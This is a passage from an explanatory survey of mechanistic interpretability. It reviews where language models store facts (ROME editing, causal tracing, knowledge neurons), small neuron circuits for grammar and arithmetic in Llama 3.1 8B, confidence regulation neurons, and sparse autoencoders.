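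Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME runs the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the layer's neuron activations at the last token. This average is the key $k_*$. Next, it searches for a layer output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it continues "The Space Needle is a". It then replaces the matrix with

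$$\hat{W} = W_{\text{out}} + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_{\text{out}}\,k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the edit changes the output by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$, which is small when the two keys have little in common. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys usually vary, and its inverse gives less weight to directions that many keys share.

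The edit adds some multiple of the same vector $\Lambda$ to the output weights of every neuron in the layer. It therefore tests whether the layer as a whole can hold a fact, but does not show whether single neurons do.

The test used a new dataset, CounterFact, which contains 21,919 false statements with related prompts. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The paraphrase score is the same measure on reworded prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer still has the higher probability.

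| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J | None | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
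| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Only ROME scored well on all three measures. After a ROME edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he worked with a fellow physician and invented the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy.

The scores are somewhat generous, because an edit only has to make the new answer more probable than the true one. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable by an average of 98 percentage points on the original prompt but 63 on paraphrases. Volunteers also found the edited model's text slightly less fluent than text from a model edited by limited fine-tuning. Edits work in only one direction, so changing the model's answer to "The Space Needle is in" does not change its answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

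A ROME edit also leaves a trace in the weights, because it shifts every row of the edited matrix by a multiple of one vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) used this trace to identify the edited layer and the kind of relation the edit concerned.

### What a successful edit shows

Meng and colleagues saw their edits as confirming the tracing results. Edits at the last subject token generalised best in the middle layers, where tracing also found the largest average effects. But if editing works by replacing a stored fact, editing each fact should work best in the layers where tracing locates it.

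Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J reproduced correctly. Tracing located many of them outside the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit (4 to 9), for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Edits in layer 6 still achieved, on average, 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. The figure was above 96% in every other layer they tried except the last.

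The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative, at −0.13, in layer 6. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Edits that nearly always succeed leave little variation for tracing to explain. That cannot be the only reason tracing explains so little, because the researchers found similar results with paraphrase and specificity scores, in GPT-2 XL, and with other editing methods. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer when noise was added to the subject. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

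Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to do so. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in layer 6 can contribute a signal for "Paris" that outweighs a signal for "Seattle" from layer 18. The original fact may still be in the weights after the edit.

A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can supply a fact, but not that it did so before the edit. Training on synthetic biographies similarly shows that attention layers can supply facts. Tracing is still evidence of where information passes through the model, but ROME's high scores add little to that evidence.

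### Knowledge neurons and grammar neurons

In 2022, Dai and colleagues made a stronger claim, that a fact depends on a handful of "knowledge neurons". They studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, describe the method and apply it to grammar. Let $P(z)$ be the probability of the correct answer when neuron $i$ has the value $z$ and everything else in its layer stays the same. The neuron's attribution score is

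$$a_i \int_0^1 P'(\gamma a_i)\, d\gamma = P(a_i) - P(0)$$

The left side adds up the neuron's influence as its activation rises from zero to its actual value $a_i$. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the result is how much the probability would drop if the neuron's activation were zero.

The search keeps neurons that score highly on most prompts about the same fact. The version Niu and colleagues use adjusts the required share of prompts until two to five neurons remain. The small number of neurons therefore results partly from the search and does not by itself show that a fact is concentrated in a few places.

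Setting the chosen neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer and left other tokens largely unaffected, but it usually didn't change the model's answer. Niu and colleagues cite success rates of 2% to 48% for edits of this kind, depending on the model and dataset. In Meng and colleagues' test on GPT-2 XL, editing knowledge neurons raised efficacy only from 22.2% to 28.7%.

Niu and colleagues then ran the search on pairs such as "those horses" and "that horses", where only one version is grammatical. In BERT, they found one neuron for plural determiners and another for singular ones. The search identified the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and setting it to zero also made other plural words, such as "several" and "both", less likely. The grammar neurons were in the same upper layers as the knowledge neurons and scored about as highly on measures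 of concentration. As with facts, removing the grammar neurons rarely changed the model's answer. Its accuracy fell by 2 to 5 percentage points on the four tests reported in detail.

The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which can modify a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often modifies a plural one. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons track which words tend to appear together, and that the method finds nothing specific to factual knowledge.

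Niu and colleagues make a similar argument about ROME. After GPT-2 XL was edited to complete "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer" instead of "dentist", it still gave "dentist" when the prompt said "tooth pain". After an edit that made it name Rome as the capital of Canada, it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". They conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

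The capital example is weak evidence for this, since an edit about Canada does not imply that Italy has a different capital, and Meng and colleagues had already said that edits work in one direction. The toothache example is more informative because ROME changes the answer for "tooth pain" only if that phrase produces a key similar to the one for "toothache". The failure therefore suggests that the edited layer represents the two phrases differently. But a table of one-way associations between phrases still stores features and what follows from them, whether or not it counts as knowledge.

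In the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small, attribution seems to find neurons that are not specific to any fact. Balogh ran the attribution search on 20 prompts, and eight of the neurons he classes as routing neurons each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points, although we would expect it to fall if those neurons stored the answer. GPT-2 is a different kind of model from BERT, and the last layer may do a different job from earlier ones.

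### How a model retrieves one fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how the answer gets from the subject's position to the end of the prompt. The study used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple".

At the last token of "Beats Music", the early layers build up information about the company. To measure this, the researchers multiplied the residual stream by the unembedding matrix and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They calculated what share of these tokens appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose from layer to layer and approached 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

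This information comes mainly from MLP layers. Removing the MLP outputs of ten consecutive early layers at this position lowered the share of related tokens by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention outputs. However, a related token is not necessarily a correct fact. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok" and "Thailand".

Meanwhile, attention copies information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last position. In higher layers, attention at the last position then extracts "Apple" from the "Beats Music" position. The researchers established this order by blocking attention from the last position to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered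 it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the answer was the top token in at least one attention layer's output at the last position, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. At the subject's position, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average before attention moved it to first place, so the attention layers did more than copy the strongest token from there.

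Some of the knowledge is in the attention weights. For about 30% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the researchers found an attention head whose weights, read on their own, map one of the subject's tokens to the answer. Such a head could link "Beats" to "Apple" without help from an MLP layer. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) likewise found that several independent mechanisms each add to the correct answer's score. A fact may therefore have no single location, which would also help explain why tracing and editing disagree.

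### Narrowing a lookup to five layers

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain the MLP part of this process neuron by neuron in *Fact Finding*, the Google DeepMind study that found the baseball neuron in Pythia 2.8B. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players, choosing only those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

Google DeepMind's team first removed as much of the model as it could:

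| What remains | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 100% |
| Layers before 16, followed by a fixed linear readout | 98% |
| Layers up to 6, followed by the same readout | About 90% |
| The same, without the earlier text and without attention from layer 2 onwards | 85% |

The readout uses the weights of one attention head and the unembedding, so it needed no training and could not have learned the athletes' sports itself. Random guessing among three sports would be right a third of the time.

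In the remaining circuit for two-token names, attention in layers 0 and 1 adds a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. MLP layers 2 to 6, which together have about 50,000 neurons, then turn the sum into a representation from which a linear map can extract the sport. The circuit does not need the words "plays the sport of", so the model seems to look up an athlete's sport whenever it processes the name.

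The team then tried to explain what happens inside the five layers. Its case against neurons that detect a full name directly rested partly on a measure of how much a neuron behaves like a logical AND:

$$\text{excess} = a(\text{Michael Jordan}) - a(\text{Michael Smith}) - a(\text{Keith Jordan}) + a(\text{Keith Smith})$$

The excess is zero if the two names contribute separately and positive if the neuron responds specially to the combination. Google DeepMind's team measured this excess before and after the activation function in the neurons that most directly affect the answer. In the median case, the activation function produced only about 23% of the excess. The rest was already in the neuron's input, so earlier layers must have begun to combine the names.

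The researchers also considered a two-stage process in which early layers scramble each name into a nearly random vector, so that "Michael Jordan" no longer resembles "Michael Smith", and later layers look up the scrambled vector. Pure scrambling would not make the sport easier to read and would treat famous and unknown names alike. But the sport became gradually easier to read from layer to layer, and known names produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones. A looser version, in which the early layers mostly scramble but also add some information, fits the results, though the team found it extremely hard to test.

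### Whether a lookup has a simpler description

The Google DeepMind team later argued that its failure was not very surprising. It distinguished tasks that a model can solve with general rules from tasks that it can only memorise. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers does not help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's team. An image classifier, by contrast, can use edges as an intermediate step because many images share them. If facts are unrelated, they share no property that would help predict the answer, so the intermediate neurons have nothing general to represent.

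Any neuron can still be described by a table of its activations on every athlete, such as 3 on LeBron James and 1 on Aaron Judge. The circuit's output is then a sum of thousands of these tables. This description is exact, but it is no shorter than a list of athletes and their sports, and it explains nothing about names outside the list.

The argument shows that a model can do this task without interpretable steps, but it doesn't rule them out. Using one neuron per athlete would be wasteful but easy to interpret. The theoretical designs that give each feature its own small group of neurons could also be understood. However, training doesn't obviously favour these arrangements over less readable ones that work equally well.

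A memory's contents can be hard to shorten even when its method of storage is easy to describe. A telephone directory, for example, cannot be shortened much, but "names in alphabetical order" explains how to use it. Dugan and colleagues construct MLP layers that hold a chosen set of facts, so at least one method of storing facts in an MLP has a short description. It is not known whether trained models use anything similar.

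Few real facts are completely unrelated. Google DeepMind's team points out that most English plurals follow a rule and only exceptions such as "children" need memorising, and that a surname or its cultural origin can hint at an athlete's sport. A model could use interpretable features for these partial rules and an uninterpretable lookup table for the rest. The team deliberately made the task of recalling athletes' sports close to pure memorisation, so their results are little evidence of how well researchers could understand MLP layers that do other things.

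### Newer models

Causal tracing remains a central method, according to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). Its main result has held up in newer models, though with a larger role for attention. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, some of them diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. In all four, MLP layers had most of the early effect at the last subject token, and attention had most of the late effect where the answer appears. Early attention layers also contributed in a Qwen model and in Dream, a diffusion model whose training started from Qwen's weights.

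*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured how attention and MLP layers work together in LLaDA-8B, another diffusion model. Restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 gave a recovery score of 0.78, restoring the attention in layer 0 gave 0.24, and restoring both gave 0.94. Layer 0 attention may do the same job as the first attention layers in Pythia, which combine the parts of a name before the MLP layers look it up.

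No single MLP layer in LLaDA-8B scored above about 0.03. Eight such effects would add up to at most 0.24, far below the 0.78 that the same layers achieved together. Either the layers build on one another's results, as they do in Pythia, or the probability of the answer rises steeply only once enough of them have contributed. Either way, testing one layer at a time would greatly underestimate how much the MLP layers do.

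## Intervention: small groups of neurons that carry out a task

For some tasks, a few hundred neurons account for nearly all of what the MLP layers contribute. Researchers have found small groups of neurons that handle grammar, arithmetic and simple reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them by removing either the group or the neurons around it. Such groups may be the exception, though. A search over ten million prompts found groups that explained part of the model's computation on only about 10% of new prompts.

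### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. They used four sentence templates. In the simplest, the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". A harder template puts another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The behaviour score $m$ is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

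To find a circuit, the researchers rank all neurons by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributes to $m$, averaged over 300 pairs of sentences. They keep the top-ranked neurons, set all the others to their average activations, and calculate faithfulness on 40 new pairs. To measure completeness, they ablate the top-ranked neurons instead. They repeat both measurements for circuits of different sizes.

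About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. The researchers counted a neuron separately at each token position, so the circuit uses at most about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, well under a thousandth. But the circuit explains a narrow behaviour. Because $m$ compares only two forms of the same verb, a circuit can get a perfect score without explaining why the model expects a verb at all.

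The researchers also read automated descriptions and top examples for a larger circuit of 500 neurons. Most of its neurons at the subject are in the middle layers and represent whether the noun is singular or plural. Those at the last position are in the final layers and represent the form of the verb. One neuron in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages. The neuron with the highest attribution, in layer 30, is harder to summarise because it is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A small circuit can therefore include neurons with no simple meaning.

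### Why earlier neuron circuits were larger

Many researchers had described circuits using the learned features of sparse autoencoders because they believed neurons were a poor basis. Arora and colleagues traced much of the neurons' apparent disadvantage to two choices in earlier comparisons.

One was where to measure activations. Earlier studies had used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, after the matrix $W_{\text{down}}$, as their "neurons". In Llama 3.1 8B, this output has 4,096 coordinates, and a single neuron's output vector usually affects nearly all of them, so keeping one neuron's contribution would mean keeping thousands of coordinates. The output space also has no privileged basis. When the researchers measured the activations before $W_{\text{down}}$ instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They found the same in the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

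The other choice was how to estimate attribution. The usual method, integrated gradients, resembles the one used to find knowledge neurons. It averages the gradient of $m$ over several steps between a neuron's activation $a'$ on a contrasting sentence (such as "The parent") and its activation $a$ on the original one. This took ten backward passes through the model, and other researchers had found the results noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues replaced it with a method called RelP, which needs one pass:

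$$\text{attribution} = (a - a')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

RelP calculates this gradient in a simplified version of the model. It treats the attention pattern, the factor that rescales the residual stream, and the nonlinear part of the SiLU as constants, fixed at their values for the current text. The simplified model is linear except for the product inside each gated neuron. Multiplying the input by the gradient would count that product twice, because for $f(x) = (g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)$ the result is $2f(x)$. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product. The simplification affects only the ranking of neurons, and the researchers tested the resulting circuits by ablation in the original model.

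With both changes, circuits made of neurons were about as small as those made of sparse-autoencoder features at the same faithfulness and completeness. This was also true when the method had no contrasting sentences to compare with. The result removes one argument for learned features, that they give smaller circuits, but it does not measure how easy each unit is to understand.

The connections are much less sparse. Reaching a faithfulness above 80% took about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 neurons with the highest attribution. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and suggest grouping neurons with similar roles.

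### From Dallas to Austin

Neurons might also reveal the intermediate steps of a longer computation. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model could first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital. Arora and colleagues traced how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B processes this question. After removing 12 neurons that appeared in the circuit for every task, they found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens.

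From the 257, they chose 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Example of a neuron in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Responds to "capital" in several languages |
| State | 6 | Responds to statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Responds to various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Responds to Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Fires where the name of a state capital comes next |
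| Say Austin | 3 | Promotes words ending in "un" |

The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a constant between −4 and 4. For every group except "State", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. We would not expect this mistake if the model had simply memorised "Austin" as the answer for Dallas.

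The test has some weaknesses. The researchers selected the neurons by hand and chose a different constant for each group, and the 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the circuit they traced. A second test relied less on such choices. The researchers changed the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23, which was active across a set of 50 similar questions. On most of them, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

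### Arithmetic as a collection of rules

Arithmetic is a useful test case because researchers can vary both numbers and see exactly when a neuron fires. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studies how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. The 200 most important neurons in each of these 16 layers, about 1.5% of their neurons, were enough to closely reproduce the full model's behavior on these prompts. For each of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, about 45% of the important neurons are important only for that operation.

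Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active in subtraction problems when the result is between 150 and 180, and its output weights raise the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a given number. Several such rules together can determine an answer that one alone cannot. If one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180 and another raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are raised by both.

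An automated procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one rule. This figure depends on which rules the researchers thought of and on their threshold for a match, which was a 60% overlap between the prompts that activate the neuron and those that fit the rule. The ablation tests are stronger evidence. On average, removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% to 66% on prompts that the rule applies to, and lowered it less on other prompts. The remaining rules still supported the right answer. Accuracy fell much further when Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons from all the rules that applied to a prompt than when they removed the same number from other rules.

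The researchers call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and argue that the models neither memorise every sum nor follow a general algorithm. They also looked at why the model makes mistakes, and found that the problems it got wrong had, on average, more applicable neurons than those it got right, but that these neurons added slightly less to the score of the correct answer.

### Twenty-eight neurons for sums, months and hours

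*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a more orderly mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B. To answer questions such as "What is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months on a loop and could have moved six steps along it.

They showed this by copying part of the residual stream from one prompt to another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer "14", or sometimes "114". Even on questions about months that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the copied information gave the correct sum (here, 30) in 63% of cases. The model could add the numbers but had trouble converting the sum back to a month.

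Most of the addition in this mechanism happens in the MLP layer of block 18. The researchers found a small set of directions in the residual stream that encode the sum, then selected the neurons whose output vectors lie largely within those directions. They chose the threshold for this by eye, and only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons passed it. With one exception, the neurons selected for months, weekdays and hours were all among the 28 selected for ordinary addition.

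| Task | Full model | 28 neurons set to zero | All other neurons in the layer set to zero | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

These neurons represent a sum $n$ by its position on several circles of different lengths. On a circle of length $T$, the position is

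$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

so numbers that differ by $T$ share a position. The circle of length 10 represents the last digit, and the circle of length 2 represents whether the sum is odd or even. The other lengths are 5, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron belongs to one circle. It fires periodically as the sum increases, and its output vector points in a fixed direction in the plane of that circle. The contributions of all the neurons for a circle add up to a vector that points to the correct position.

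Gated neurons suit this method because adding two angles requires multiplication:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one projection to read the first number and the other to read the second. For example, one neuron's gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, such as 15:00, while its other projection responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five.

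A circle of length 100 could in principle distinguish all the sums by itself, but neighbouring numbers are close together on a large circle, and the circles of length 2 help to separate them. When the researchers removed just the two neurons that distinguish odd from even sums, the model gave more probability to the months on either side of the correct one.

This is one of the most complete accounts of what neurons in a large language model do, but it covers only one layer of one model. The set of 28 neurons probably omits some neurons for longer circles, because most of the errors it causes are in sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February and could not fully explain how the model numbers the days of the week.

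The two accounts of arithmetic disagree less than they seem to. A neuron that fires when the sum ends in 7 could count as a rule about results or as part of a circle of length 10. The circle account is more informative for addition because it explains how the neurons' contributions combine, but it does not cover the rules for ranges of numbers, or subtraction, multiplication and division.

Arora and colleagues also found neurons for the last digit of a sum when they traced 10,000 addition problems. For each of the ten digits, at least one neuron's attribution separated sums ending in that digit from all others well, and for some digits almost perfectly. But the neurons' automated descriptions mostly left this out. For example, the description of the neuron for sums ending in 1 was about the word "and" before lists. A description based on the texts that activate a neuron can therefore miss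 a precise function that appears only in a particular task.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons contribute to nearly every task without representing anything about the task's content. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 that seemed to make predictions less certain, and suggested that it worked by changing how the model rescales the residual stream. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this explanation.

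In GPT-2 small, the unembedding matrix reduces about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions to almost nothing, and the confidence neurons write almost entirely in these directions. To test whether these neurons act through the final rescaling, the researchers set neurons to their average activations, once with the rescaling factor free to change and once with it held fixed. Fixing the factor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much or most of the effect for six confidence neurons. The researchers found similar neurons in models from four other families, with up to 7 billion parameters.

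One of these neurons limits the model's confidence when text repeats. When a passage appears twice in a row, the model becomes very confident during the second copy because it can look up what came next in the first, and the neuron becomes more active. When Stolfo and colleagues held the neuron at its average activation from the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, fell by up to 70%. The neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents very large losses when the model is confident and wrong. Its activity depends on attention heads that detect repeated text, and it returned almost to its usual level when the researchers disabled three of them.

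They also found neurons that move predictions towards or away from the overall frequency of each token. One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers the scores of common tokens, which brings the predictions closer to the real frequencies because the model otherwise favours common tokens too much.

Some methods of finding circuits will miss confidence neurons. RelP, for example, treats the rescaling factor as a constant, so it doesn't count a neuron's effect on that factor.

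### Searching without choosing a task

In all of these studies, researchers chose the task first and then looked for neurons. Shilov and colleagues reversed the order to find out which groups of neurons Llama 3.1 8B itself uses repeatedly. They ran the model on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, plus about half a million from other sources such as code and quiz questions. At the last token of each prompt, they gave every neuron the score

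$$\left|\,a\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial a}\,\right|$$

where $a$ is its activation and $p$ is the probability of the model's most likely next token. They recorded the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked neurons that appeared together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. A clustering algorithm then divided the resulting network into groups, which the researchers call communities. They kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

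They then tested the groups on another ten million prompts. To measure how much an ablation changed a prediction, they used the KL divergence between the original probabilities $p_i$ of the possible next tokens and the new ones $q_i$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is 0 if nothing changes. If the model was originally certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 means the token's probability has fallen to 82%, and a divergence of 0.7 means it has fallen to 50%.

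A group explains the contribution of a set of layers to a prediction if it passes three tests:

- Removing the group's neurons from those layers changes the prediction by at least 0.7.
- Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers also changes it by at least 0.7.
- Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers except the group changes it by at most 0.2.

The second test excludes layers that do not matter for the prediction, because any group of neurons in such a layer would pass the third test. In both tests, the researchers always left in place 17 neurons that score highly on more than a fifth of all prompts.

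This process produced thousands of groups, with a wide range of functions:

| Function | Neurons | End of an example prompt | Effect of removing the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a word that can follow "an" | 6 | "services play an" | "essential" becomes "crucial" |
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "five envelopes so that there" | "are" becomes "is" |
| Copy a name from earlier in the text | 7 | "should check the" | "Delta" becomes "location" |
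| Multiply | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | "47" becomes "43" |
| Suppress the word "fraction" | 2 | "we could conceivably give" | "fractions" rises from 21% to 74% |

The researchers examined the "an" group most closely. Its six neurons are in six different layers between layers 2 and 14. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing these neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, so the model's predictions changed almost completely. The exceptions were mostly common expressions such as "to give you an example", which the model could complete without the group. When the researchers instead kept the group and four of the neurons that are always important, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those six layers, the median divergence was only 0.053.

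The six neurons do much the same job. On 100 prompts, Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 combinations of them, with the rest of the six layers still ablated:

| Neurons kept from the group | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
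| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 can perform most of the task alone, yet removing it from the full group has almost no effect. A researcher who removed only one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them matters. Similar redundancy may be one reason that removing a few "knowledge neurons" usually fails to change a model's answer. Not every group is redundant. In the group that copies names, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

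### How much of the model's behaviour the groups cover

On 10.3% of the held-out prompts, at least one group passed all three tests for at least one layer. On 8.7%, a single group passed them for four or more layers at once, and on 3.3% for twelve or more. Even then, the explanation is partial, because the attention layers and the MLP layers outside the tested set still run normally.

Some of this coverage could be due to chance, because there are thousands of groups and many combinations of layers to test, and a prompt counts as covered if any of them passes. To estimate how much, the researchers shuffled neurons between groups within each layer and repeated the tests. In a smaller experiment, based on one million prompts, the shuffled groups covered about 3% of prompts and the real ones about 10%. The real groups therefore cover many more prompts than chance would, but the 10.3% probably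 includes some accidental matches.

The covered behaviours are also relatively simple. When a language model classified the groups produced by one run of the clustering algorithm, it assigned 42% to common phrases, such as "each other", and 20% to suppressing particular words. Another 3% were for grammar, but these accounted for 15% of the covered prompts because grammatical choices are frequent. Groups for retrieval and computation, including arithmetic, accounted for only 3% of the covered prompts.

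The method could miss some small groups. It covers only the last token, whereas factual recall, for example, relies heavily on MLP layers at the subject's position. At each setting of the clustering algorithm, a neuron can belong to only one group, although it may take part in several tasks. Also, if two separate groups can each produce the right prediction, removing either one changes little, so neither passes the first test.

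Attribution may also limit coverage. When Shilov and colleagues looked for the 28 addition neurons, only 17 were among the 40 highest-scoring neurons in the layer. Coverage ranged from under 3% to about 10% across the eight scoring methods they compared, which did not include RelP. More data or finer clustering seems less likely to help much. Increasing the number of clustering settings from 6 to 14 raised coverage only from 10.28% to 10.37%, and the experiment with a tenth of the prompts had reached 9.9%, though on a different set of test prompts.

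The other possibility is that most predictions need many neurons. The researchers suggest that a model may benefit from dedicating a few neurons to frequent computations that need an exact answer, such as closing a bracket, because this protects those computations from interference. Rarer or less exact computations might share neurons more widely. This would fit the theory of superposition and Google DeepMind's failure to find a simple mechanism among the roughly 50,000 neurons that look up an athlete's sport. But this method also finds frequent behaviours most easily, so the groups it found do not by themselves support this explanation.

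A more direct test would search for a separate circuit for each uncovered prompt, using a stronger attribution method and neurons at every token position. If a few hundred neurons were usually enough, the main problem would be recognising the same groups across prompts. If most prompts needed tens of thousands, small groups of neurons could explain only a minority of what the MLP layers do.

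## Substitution: replacing neurons with learned features

If single neurons mix several meanings, researchers can train a second network to find directions that each have one meaning. These learned features are often easier to describe than neurons, especially when they are only weakly active, and a few of them can reproduce most of an MLP layer's output. But they leave part of the computation unexplained, and two training runs can find mostly different features. On several benchmarks, the model's own neurons score nearly as well as learned features, and in the later layers of some models, most of the learned features active at any moment closely match single neurons.

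### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic used in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the input $x$ is the vector of neuron activations inside an MLP layer:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

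Column $i$ of $W_d$ is a unit vector giving the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is the feature's strength. The first term of the loss $L$ penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises feature activity, which keeps most features at zero.

The penalty pushes the autoencoder to learn features for common combinations of neurons. Suppose two neurons often have the activations 3 and 4 together. Two features that each copy one neuron would reconstruct these activations perfectly, with a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. One feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) would also reconstruct them perfectly, with a penalty of 5.

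The Anthropic team had first tried to train language models without polysemantic neurons, but concluded that this could not fully work, even in a model with no superposition. In their example, four equally common contexts are each followed by a different token, and one neuron is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in the first context, the model predicts perfectly there but has to guess among three tokens elsewhere, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires in two of the contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

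### A dictionary for 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and mostly analysed one with 4,096 features.

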